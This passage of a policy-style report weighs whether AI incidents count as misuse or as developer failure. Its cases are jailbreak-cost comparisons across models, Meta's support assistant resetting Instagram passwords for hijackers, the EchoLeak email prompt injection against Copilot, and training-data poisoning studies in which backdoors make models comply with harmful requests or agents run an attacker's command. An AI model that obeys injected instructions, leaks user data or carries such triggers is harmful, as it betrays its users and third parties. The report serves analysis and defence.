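The premise is well supported. Safety training relies on examples, and CNAS points out that no model generalises perfectly from them, however good the examples are. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested.

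A jailbreak alone therefore cannot make a model defective, because every model would then be defective. But a provider may still be to blame if its model is too easy to jailbreak. Any safe can be opened, and buyers still care whether a burglar would need two minutes or two hours.

The difference can be larger for AI models. Davies found that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, and attributed the gains to engineering investment. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

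Comparisons in 2026 found equally wide gaps. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks, Grok's weakest area, the estimate was $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

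These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI warned that an expert could do much better. They also come from only one set of attacks, so they don't prove that Fable 5 is secure. But Fable 5, which the government had suspended a month earlier, was among the most jailbreak-resistant models in the test, while an attacker could jailbreak two others for less than the price of a cheap laptop.

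Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, found a similar spread among newer models in November. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, contestants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 230 for an even chance of breaking Terra and 6 for Nemotron. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true numbers may be lower. They also risk losing their accounts, since a provider is more likely to notice hundreds of failed attempts than half a dozen.

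Even the newest models from leading developers differ in how easily their safeguards can be broken. In Gray Swan's tests of misuse for biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%.

A model can achieve a low break rate by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index for 56 models in December, therefore credits models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. On such a measure, Anthropic's June fix could have raised Fable 5's score by blocking the reported technique, but also lowered it by refusing more harmless requests from programmers.

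### What should count as a failure

One possible standard is what the provider has said about its product. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find jailbreaks, so the Amazon report did not contradict its general claims. The report did conflict with Anthropic's more specific statement, published after the event, that the classifiers block the generation of exploits. The problem with this standard is that providers can meet it more easily by promising less, and one that claimed nothing for its safeguards could never fail.

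FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards avoids this problem by comparing a provider with its peers. It consists of attacks that a model should withstand because other developers already defend against them. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its July tests belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and concluded that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". A provider therefore cannot excuse these weaknesses by saying that perfect robustness is impossible.

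DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, clearly failed by this measure. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts on every dangerous subject tested. The developer may not have been able to prevent every new attack, but a publicly available jailbreak written for the previous version still worked without changes.

A standard based on peers has to rise as attacks improve, however, because a safeguard that was among the best in January 2026 could be inadequate by summer. CNAS recounts that in January Anthropic's defences had withstood 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The following month the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and in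 longer tasks within days, although Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

So it matters whether the provider can still change the model once people are using it. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 because every request passes through systems it controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, its learned parameters, for anyone to download. Artificial Analysis tests these open-weight models without safety classifiers because a motivated attacker can run a copy without them. These developers can improve the next version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, so they have more reason to get the safeguards right before release.

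When a provider can still repair a model, responding slowly to a weakness may be a clearer failure than the weakness itself. Providers largely decide for themselves what counts as slow. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outside researchers any concrete way to report a jailbreak. After the suspension, Anthropic opened another channel for reports about Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

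The Amazon report got a much faster response than most researchers can expect, because it reached the White House. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the directive, even though it still considered the weakness minor.

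## Attacks on assistants at Meta and Microsoft

In spring 2026, hackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords. A year earlier, security researchers had shown that a hostile email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak its user's private data. In both cases the people at risk were the companies' own users, who had done nothing wrong, whereas in the hacking campaigns that used Claude, the attackers were Anthropic's customers and the victims were third parties.

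### The Instagram takeovers

Meta released the assistant widely in March 2026 and promised to help resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). On its product page, *Customer support*, Meta advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions". The assistant could reset passwords, change profile and privacy settings and report scams. Most of these functions were available on Facebook first, but Meta had also begun using the assistant to help some people in the United States and Canada log in to Instagram.

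The hackers asked for resets on other people's accounts and supplied their own email addresses. The system should have rejected any address that did not already belong to the account. Instead, it sent the reset link to the new address, as Meta's lawyers told Nebraska's attorney general in an *Incident Notification* (2026).

Some of the attackers wanted attention and posted pro-Iranian messages on the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and on the account of a senior US Space Force official. Others wanted short usernames, which collectors will pay for. The hackers claimed that the names they had taken would resell for more than half a million dollars (Krebs on Security, 2026).

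According to internal Meta documents cited in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Hackers got into 20,000 of them, where they could see email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates. They changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Meta gave regulators a similar figure of 20,225 people, but told Nebraska that its count for the state was an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners.

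Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were much safer. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that attackers could request resets for these accounts too, but according to Meta they could log in only to accounts without it.

### What Meta knew and what it changed

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so hackers had been using the flaw for more than six weeks before Meta noticed. On 31 May, instructions for using it were also spreading on the messaging service Telegram.

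404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* found that people who had lost their accounts could not get past the automated support to a human. Their complaints might have alerted Meta sooner, but the early ones may never have reached anyone who would have recognised the pattern.

Meta disabled the tool the same day it learned of the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made potentially affected users prove their identity before logging in again. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar ones across its services. On 1 June, spokesperson Andy Stone said the problem was resolved, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hijackings continued a day later. According to the Maine listing, affected users were due to hear from Meta on 19 June.

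The company did not change its wider plans. In the documents that Isaac and Tan saw, staff agreed to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and to leave every other product on.

### EchoLeak

Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and documents, so it reads messages from strangers alongside confidential files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could exploit this flaw, which they named EchoLeak, with one email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, the instructions could make it send private data to the attacker.

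Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open a link or an attachment. The user still had to ask Copilot something, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry*, but that is how people normally use Copilot.

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack used a single email to get past several safeguards in turn, including a classifier built to detect injected instructions and a filter that removed links.

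Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) lists it as CVE-2025-32711, with a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. Kumar and colleagues therefore record EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability, with no realised harm.

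### The argument for calling it the developer's failure

Meta gave its assistant the power to reset users' passwords, which a hacker does not have. Copilot likewise had access to an employee's files that the sender of a hostile email lacked. In each case the assistant carried out the attacker's request using authority the company had given it. When a bank clerk hands a customer's savings to an impostor, the customer expects the bank to take responsibility, whatever happens to the impostor.

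The victims also took no part in the attacks. Instagram's users had not chosen to let a chatbot reset their passwords, and many may never have used it. They could have turned on two-factor authentication, but Meta had left it optional, and a password reset should go to the account's owner even without it. Copilot's users had not neglected even an optional precaution.

The victims could not fix the flaws either. Only Meta could decide which addresses its system would accept, and only Microsoft could change how Copilot handled mail from outside. Microsoft's business customers are deployers as this report uses the term, but the fix came entirely from Microsoft, the provider.

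The companies could also foresee the danger. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to US investors. In its annual filing of 29 January 2026, Meta warned that its work on AI exposed it to "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Its next quarterly filing, on 30 April, added AI agents to the list of those whom outsiders might trick into disclosing information. By then, hackers had been tricking one of Meta's agents for almost two weeks, although Meta says it did not find out for another month. Such filings are often general, so they do not show that Meta knew of this particular flaw, but they make it hard to argue that nobody could have expected this type of attack.

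The attackers still chose the harm. Nobody at Meta decided to deface the Obama account, and the faulty address check would have done little damage if nobody had wanted to steal anything. That is a good reason to record the takeovers as misuse and to look for the people responsible, whom Reuters could not identify in *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*.

An explanation of the Meta attack should include the system's failure, because the system could have gone wrong without any attacker. If an honest user had mistyped an email address, the system would have sent the reset link to whoever owned that address. The attackers' motives explain which accounts they took, but not why a simple request was enough to take them. The system accounts for more of an attack when the attacker has to do less, and the attackers at Meta had to do less than the group behind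 the 2025 espionage campaign, which had to build a framework and invent a cover story.

The reply is stronger for EchoLeak in one way, because an ordinary email would not have got past all of Microsoft's safeguards by accident. But no attacker had chosen any harm, since researchers wrote the hostile email to try to get the flaw fixed. If the incident were recorded as misuse, there would be nobody to accuse.

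EchoLeak was thus a robustness failure found in time, and the Instagram takeovers were a mixed case. Meta came close to naming both causes in its letter to Nebraska, which describes a vulnerability in the recovery system that "was exploited by unauthorized third parties".

This doesn't prove that automating account support was a mistake. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated customer service had increased the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. An assistant without the power to act would have left some of those people locked out. Meta's failure was to let the assistant act on the basis of a check that did not work.

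### The model or its permissions

Meta accepted that part of its system had failed but denied that the failure was in the AI. "It wasn't due to the AI agent itself," Stone told Isaac and Tan, blaming "internal back-end checks". The letter to Nebraska likewise says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in separate code.

Outside experts disagreed about what kind of failure it was. Some told Reuters that the hackers had used prompt injection to persuade the chatbot. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, because Meta had let its chatbot skip the whole recovery process. Willison (2026) advised companies not to connect a support bot to anything that allows "one-shot account takeovers". Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged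 actions without privileged access controls".

Whether this was prompt injection depends on Meta's instructions to the assistant. If Meta had told it to refuse unfamiliar addresses, the hackers got it to depart from its instructions. If Meta had left that job to other software, the hackers had no instruction to override, and a simple web form connected to the same faulty check might have sent out the same links. Meta declined to give Reuters more details.

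A working address check would have stopped even the most easily fooled model from sending a reset link to a stranger. Without the check, many attempts would have failed against a model that was harder to fool, but some hackers would probably have found a request that worked. The fault in the permissions, which Meta promised to repair, therefore mattered more. David C's rule would also have prevented the takeovers, since an assistant with only a stranger's privileges could not have reset anyone else's password.

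Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, thought this kind of repair would not be enough. He expected Meta to have blocked the particular tactic, but warned that there were many others and that "they cannot be blocked as a class". He did not consider chatbots built on language models trustworthy enough for this work.

He has a point about account recovery. Some people who need it have lost access to their old email address as well as their password, so a strict address check will turn them away. Someone then has to judge whether they are who they claim to be. If the model makes that judgement, how easily it can be fooled matters again, however good the code around it is.

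Human support staff make the same mistake, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security. But a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next. Every Instagram user dealt with the same assistant, so anyone could repeat the method once it was on Telegram.

Blame for EchoLeak is harder to divide. The model was at fault for following instructions it found in an email. But Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025), an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to poor isolation between trust boundaries, which concerns how Microsoft built the product around the model. Willison calls the dangerous design a "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads untrusted material, and can send data out. Removing any one of these would stop the theft.

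Removing the first two would also remove most of Copilot's value, because an office assistant that cannot read the user's files or incoming mail can do little. Microsoft could still restrict how data gets out, but it was already filtering links before Aim Labs found a way around the filter. Changing the permissions could fix Meta's problem with little effect on most users, but Microsoft had to balance safety and usefulness.

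Kumar and colleagues treat all agent failures as system failures, because the consequences depend on the model's credentials, tools and delegated authority as well as its behaviour. That label seems right whenever a single company controls the whole product. Engineers can use Meta's defence that the AI agent worked properly to decide where to look for the fault, but the failure is still Meta's.

The division of responsibility matters more when one company supplies the model and another decides what it can do. Reuters describes an attacker who tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into selling an SUV for $1. Whoever deployed the bot could have prevented this by giving it no authority over prices. The model's provider was responsible for making the model harder to trick.

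### How researchers report a vulnerability

Aim Labs and Microsoft followed coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and the details become public once the vendor has fixed it. Some vendors also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

A CVE identifier gives the flaw a single name, so readers can be sure that the journalists, academics and rival security companies who wrote about CVE-2025-32711 all meant the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues rely on these identifiers to avoid counting a flaw more than once when it appears in several sources.

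The severity score also depends on the flaw itself, regardless of how many attackers have used it. EchoLeak scored 9.3 because an attacker could exploit it over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, and could expose highly confidential data. By contrast, under the severity scales for jailbreaks that followed the Fable 5 dispute, a jailbreak can score lower simply because other models already offer the same help.

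Vulnerability reporting assumes a flaw in the product. A record names the affected product and versions, and does not require an attacker. This approach fit EchoLeak so well that hardly anyone described it as misuse.

Responsible disclosure also catches problems that incident reporting would miss. Of the 487 events in the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, 199 came from responsible disclosure. Only 2 of those involved real harm, compared with 92 of the 110 attacks or attempts seen in the wild. The collection is not a random sample, so these figures do not measure how often agents fail, but they suggest that a reporting system that only records cases with a victim would include very few of the flaws that researchers find first.

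However, private reporting prevents customers from taking precautions until they learn of the flaw. Microsoft needed about four months to fix a critical flaw in Copilot, and companies that used Copilot in that time did not know about it. Earlier publication would have warned them, but it would also have shown criminals what to try. As far as anyone knows, the secrecy kept criminals from exploiting the flaw before it was fixed.

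By contrast, people who knew about the Instagram flaw used it, then shared it with others. A bounty might have persuaded one of them to tell Meta instead, but it would have had to compete with the resale value of the stolen usernames.

### Which flaws qualify for a bounty

A prompt injection such as EchoLeak is easy to recognise as a security flaw, because an outsider gets data that the system should have kept private. Jailbreaks are harder to classify this way, because the attacker is usually the account holder, no one else's data leaks, and the harm depends on what the attacker does with the answer. A security team could reasonably leave jailbreaks to the people who train the model or enforce the terms of use.

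Bounty rules often make the same distinction. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws. They argue that bounties should also cover failures of safety and trustworthiness. Many companies offer only an email address, which gives the finder no good way to track a report. Gleave credits OpenAI and Anthropic with dedicated channels for jailbreaks, but such a channel does not guarantee a reward.

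When the rules exclude a flaw, fewer people hear about it. The finder cannot expect to be paid and may have reason to fear a lawsuit, because a provider's terms of service can prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, which a researcher may need to do. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers therefore never report what they find, and that others tell only one developer. A company cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and a flaw reported to one developer may also exist in its competitors' systems.

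Excluding jailbreaks from the vulnerability system also affects how people later classify an attack that uses one. If a jailbreak never enters the system, the first public record of it may come from such an attack. By then there is a culprit and a victim, which gives the developer a reason to describe the event as misuse.

### A shared report for AI flaws

In 2025 a group of 34 specialists in fields including machine learning, law and security proposed a reporting system that would cover all these cases. Two of its members, Longpre and Appel, use "flaw" broadly, to include jailbreaks, data leaks and bad mental health advice.

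The proposal is based on a standard form. The finder names the system, records when the problem occurred, explains how to reproduce it and identifies the policy it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to deal with first. When the flaw is in a model's output, the finder should also measure how often it appears, because a language model may respond differently each time. A harmful answer that occurs once in ten thousand attempts is a different problem from one that occurs every other time, and a single screenshot cannot show how often the answer occurs.

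Providers would promise safe harbour, meaning they would not take legal action against researchers without evidence that the researchers had broken the rules of engagement. They would also let people report anonymously and track repairs. The proposed form does not require an attack to have occurred, so a researcher could use it for the Fable 5 jailbreak as easily as for EchoLeak.

The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to every organisation that might need to act. This addresses a weakness in how companies handled EchoLeak. Willison had already seen the same basic attack in a dozen products, but Aim Labs sent its report to Microsoft, and other companies with similar assistants may have learned the details only in June. A centre could have warned them while Microsoft was working on its fix.

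It would also have meant telling more people about a flaw that nobody had repaired. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that early reporting is riskier when systems share a flaw. If one recipient fixes its product quickly and talks about it, customers of slower companies are exposed. The centre would have to decide in each case whom to trust with the details and how long to wait for the last company to finish.

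It would probably have done less for Instagram's users. Meta's faulty check was in its own code, so other companies had no identical bug to look for, and the people who found it used it to steal accounts instead of reporting it. A warning about the general design might still have been useful. Meta was preparing to sell support agents to other businesses, and Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that the problem was not specific to Meta. Kirda said that scammers who used to target people are now targeting agents as well.

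## Data poisoning, from Microsoft's Tay to recent cases

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn about language from the people it talked to. According to Fortune (2016), pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, started offensive conversations with it within 24 hours. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist tweets, and Microsoft shut it down.

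Microsoft attributed the Tay incident to both an attack and its own failure. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but he also admitted that the company had made a "critical oversight" and, as PCWorld reported, took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

### Repeating, learning and poisoning

Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and press accounts differed. Fortune wrote that Tay learned from the abuse and then produced its own. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) described a vulnerability that made Tay repeat vile statements. According to PCWorld, many people believed that when users asked Tay to repeat a phrase, it also learned the phrase and used it later.

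The pranksters poisoned Tay's data if the bot went on to use their phrases with people who had not asked for them. If Tay only repeated phrases on request, its responses to other users would not have changed, and Microsoft could have fixed the problem by removing the repeat function.

Poisoning a modern language model usually takes longer than poisoning Tay did. Most models learn before release, so one abusive conversation does not change how the model responds to the next person. An attacker has to get material into the training data and wait for a developer to use it. With Tay, the attack and the harm happened in public within a day, and Microsoft could end both by switching off one bot.

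### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that poisoning would become harder as models grew. Larger models train on more text, and earlier experiments had given the attacker a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the share mattered.

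The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, making 72 models in all.

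The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but did not work reliably in any of them with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found a similar pattern when they poisoned the examples that teach a trained model to refuse harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the researchers mixed them with 1,000 clean ones or 100,000. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, so poisoning can enable a later jailbreak.

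The main result is about a fairly harmless behaviour in fairly small models. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing code with hidden flaws, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training (pretraining) survive the further training that a model normally gets before release. In one of their experiments, extra training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

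### What this means for screening

If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million clean documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of these would flag about 155,000 harmless documents, compared with only 250 poisoned ones in the whole set. A developer can discard that much text without much harm, so missing poisoned documents is the greater danger.

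A filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in this study. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 25,000 documents, and even if the filter caught 99% of them, 250 would remain. A filter that works against a small attack may therefore fail against a bigger one, and developers can't rely on the amount of clean text to dilute the poison.

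Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a training set at all.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get planted text into pretraining data. They simulated adding text to the comment sections of ordinary web pages, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind an open training set. An attempt on a randomly chosen page had about a 0.13% chance of success, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but they did not test it on live websites, whose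 defences against bots might stop many of the comments.

### Whether poison survives later training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of poisoned text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. After the model was trained to follow instructions using clean data, less than 3 points of that increase remained.

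In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when a user's request contained a certain kind of file path. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

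Larger models kept more of the poison in this experiment but lost more of it in Graf and colleagues' experiment. One possible explanation is that Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, while Graf and colleagues planted a general preference. Neither result comes from a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

Hu and colleagues also needed far more than 250 documents for their strongest attack, probably about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a less effective trigger, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The research does not show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial agent.

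### Propaganda sites and assistants' memories

Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected attempt at poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, concluded that the network was almost certainly meant to influence language models. By November 2025, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier.

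A chatbot may also find such a page through a web search. This is not poisoning in the strict sense, and the provider can stop it by blocking the site. But if a developer has trained a model on the page, blocking the site will not remove what the model has learned.

DFRLab could not show that this had happened with Pravda. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's pages existed. The model completed an older article from the Russian outlet RT, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word when given the opening. But the lab found no trace in the model of another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. A page in the archive may never reach a model, and a model that can recite an article will not necessarily present the article's claims to users as true.

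The evidence from search is also weaker than early reports suggested. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that only 5% supported the disinformation the researchers asked about. About 8% cited Pravda sites, almost always in response to very specific questions. The researchers attributed this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is so scarce that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. Their study used only 13 questions and cannot rule out effects on future models.

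A case from February 2026 involved ordinary businesses trying to influence AI assistants that save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 attempts by 31 companies, some of them in health and finance, to plant favourable notes about themselves. The companies hid instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Free tools made the buttons easy to add.

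Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning, but it is prompt injection with a lasting effect. It changes the notes, which the user can usually delete, and leaves the model's training data and parameters unchanged. In Microsoft's imagined example, an executive clicks one of these buttons and weeks later gets a biased recommendation for an expensive contract. Microsoft documented real attempts, but its examples of harm were hypothetical, and the technique worked better on some assistants than on others.

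### Why the attacker is hard to identify

In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could trace requests to accounts and ban those accounts, but a developer that finds a backdoor in its training data may have no account to examine. The text could have come from an anonymous comment on someone else's website, which a crawler copied into an archive with billions of other pages. Outsiders have even less evidence because, as DFRLab notes, they cannot precisely reconstruct what a model was trained on.

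The developer may not notice the attack. The poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiment did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, and almost never produced the command without the trigger. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, so even someone who read one of the documents might not have suspected anything.

Data poisoning sometimes has no single attacker. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers in about seven months. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary probably drew this claim from search results, but a crowd could also put false stories into training data without any member contributing much. Some members might intend sabotage, while others might just find it funny.

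Records can get basic facts wrong even when the culprits are known. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the planted notes to more than 50 companies, although Microsoft counted 31.

### Why the repair is hard to complete

Further training on clean data weakened the effects of poisoning in several experiments, so DFRLab is probably too strong in describing full retraining as the only fix once a model has learned harmful content. But *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively from a deployed model.

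A repair can also look complete when it isn't, because training on clean data can deactivate a backdoor without eliminating it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. When they then trained the model on clean examples of preferred answers, the backdoor almost never worked. When they poisoned those later examples as well, it worked again, even though the later poison had little effect by itself in one of the set-ups.

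Before retraining from scratch, the developer has to find the poisoned documents, or the new model may learn the same backdoor. If the developer has published the old model's weights, people can keep using their copies.

Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run and to limit what the agent may do. Those measures could prevent the harm without removing the backdoor from the model.

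### The argument for recording both causes

Data poisoning is the strongest argument for answering "both". A backdoor of this kind requires someone to plant the documents and a developer to train on them without filtering them out. The model would not have the backdoor if either of them had acted differently.

A jailbreak usually causes a failure in the same conversation, but an attack through training data may come years before the failure. RT published its article about the laboratories in January 2023, and DFRLab reported in April 2026 that it could still get a Meta model to reproduce the article. In a real poisoning case, the attacker might have deleted the page long before anyone was harmed. An investigator who looked only at the day of the harm would find a malfunctioning model and perhaps no sign of an attack.

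Several companies may also be involved. A website's owner decides whether strangers can post there, an archive decides which pages to collect, and a developer decides which to keep. Another business may then give the model access to its computers. If the incident is recorded only as misuse, the record leaves out all the organisations that can still fix something. If it is recorded only as the developer's failure, investigators may not realise that someone planted the documents deliberately and that they should look for more.

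The label "both" does not fit every case, though one could object that every successful attack has an attacker and a weakness, so the label does not help anyone decide what to do. The Fable 5 jailbreak had no malicious attacker. And if data voids, or gaps in reliable information, explain the Pravda citations, chatbots might have relied on another poor source without anyone trying to influence them. The network would still be responsible for writing the falsehoods, but blocking its sites would leave the gaps. Alyukov and colleagues instead suggest warnings on poorly covered subjects and more support for reliable sources.

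The objection is right that the word "both" is not enough by itself. A useful record would also identify what each party could have done. For a backdoor planted through website comments that later made a company's agent run a harmful command, it might look like this:

| Party | Part in the harm | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Planted the documents | Investigators look for the culprit and for other planted text |
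| Website owner | Let strangers post freely | Require accounts and moderate comments |
| Developer | Trained on the documents | Screen user comments separately, check where text came from, and retrain if necessary |
| Deployer | Let the agent run the command | Limit its permissions and require approval for risky commands |

The evidence may be stronger for some causes than for others, so it helps if a record can show how certain each one is. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one scheme that allows this. The developer usually has the most to do, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to protect high-risk systems against poisoning. But a deployer can restrict an agent without waiting for the developer to find the poison or train another model.

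## How incident databases code an attack

Researchers and officials use several public databases of cases of harm caused by AI systems to learn what goes wrong and how often. Each database sorts its records with a coding scheme, a set of questions with fixed answers. An attack can fit more than one answer, so the same event may appear as misuse in one database and as a malfunction in another.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. A system can be implicated without being at fault, so the definition includes attacks of every kind. The database hosts several coding schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may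 classify the same incident differently. According to the paper, none of the schemes covers every incident.

### Entity, intent and timing

One of these schemes comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks extracted from earlier publications. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, to classify causes, the coder records which entity "is presented as the main cause" (a human, an AI or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

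The answers do not separate attackers from developers very well. "Human" covers both someone who misuses a system and someone who chose poor training data. An intentional outcome is one expected "from pursuing a specific goal", but the definition does not specify whose goal. The pranksters wanted Tay to post racist tweets, and Microsoft did not. *Incident 6*, the AI Incident Database's record of Tay, lists the cause as AI, the intent as unintentional and the timing as post-deployment. A reader who saw only these codes would think the chatbot had gone wrong by itself.

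Of the 988 incidents with MIT codes, 416 are coded as intentional, but only 281 have a human as the main cause and 8 have "other". At least 127 must therefore be coded as both intentional and caused mainly by AI, which is puzzling. Presumably a person intended the harm in most of these, and the coder recorded the AI they used as the cause.

Timing is hard to code for data poisoning because the attacker may act before the model's release and the harm may come years after it. The scheme includes the answer "other" for risks that can occur both before and after deployment, but only 8 incidents have it.

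The MIT scheme also sorts incidents into seven domains and divides each of them further by the kind of risk. An attack can fall under any of these headings:

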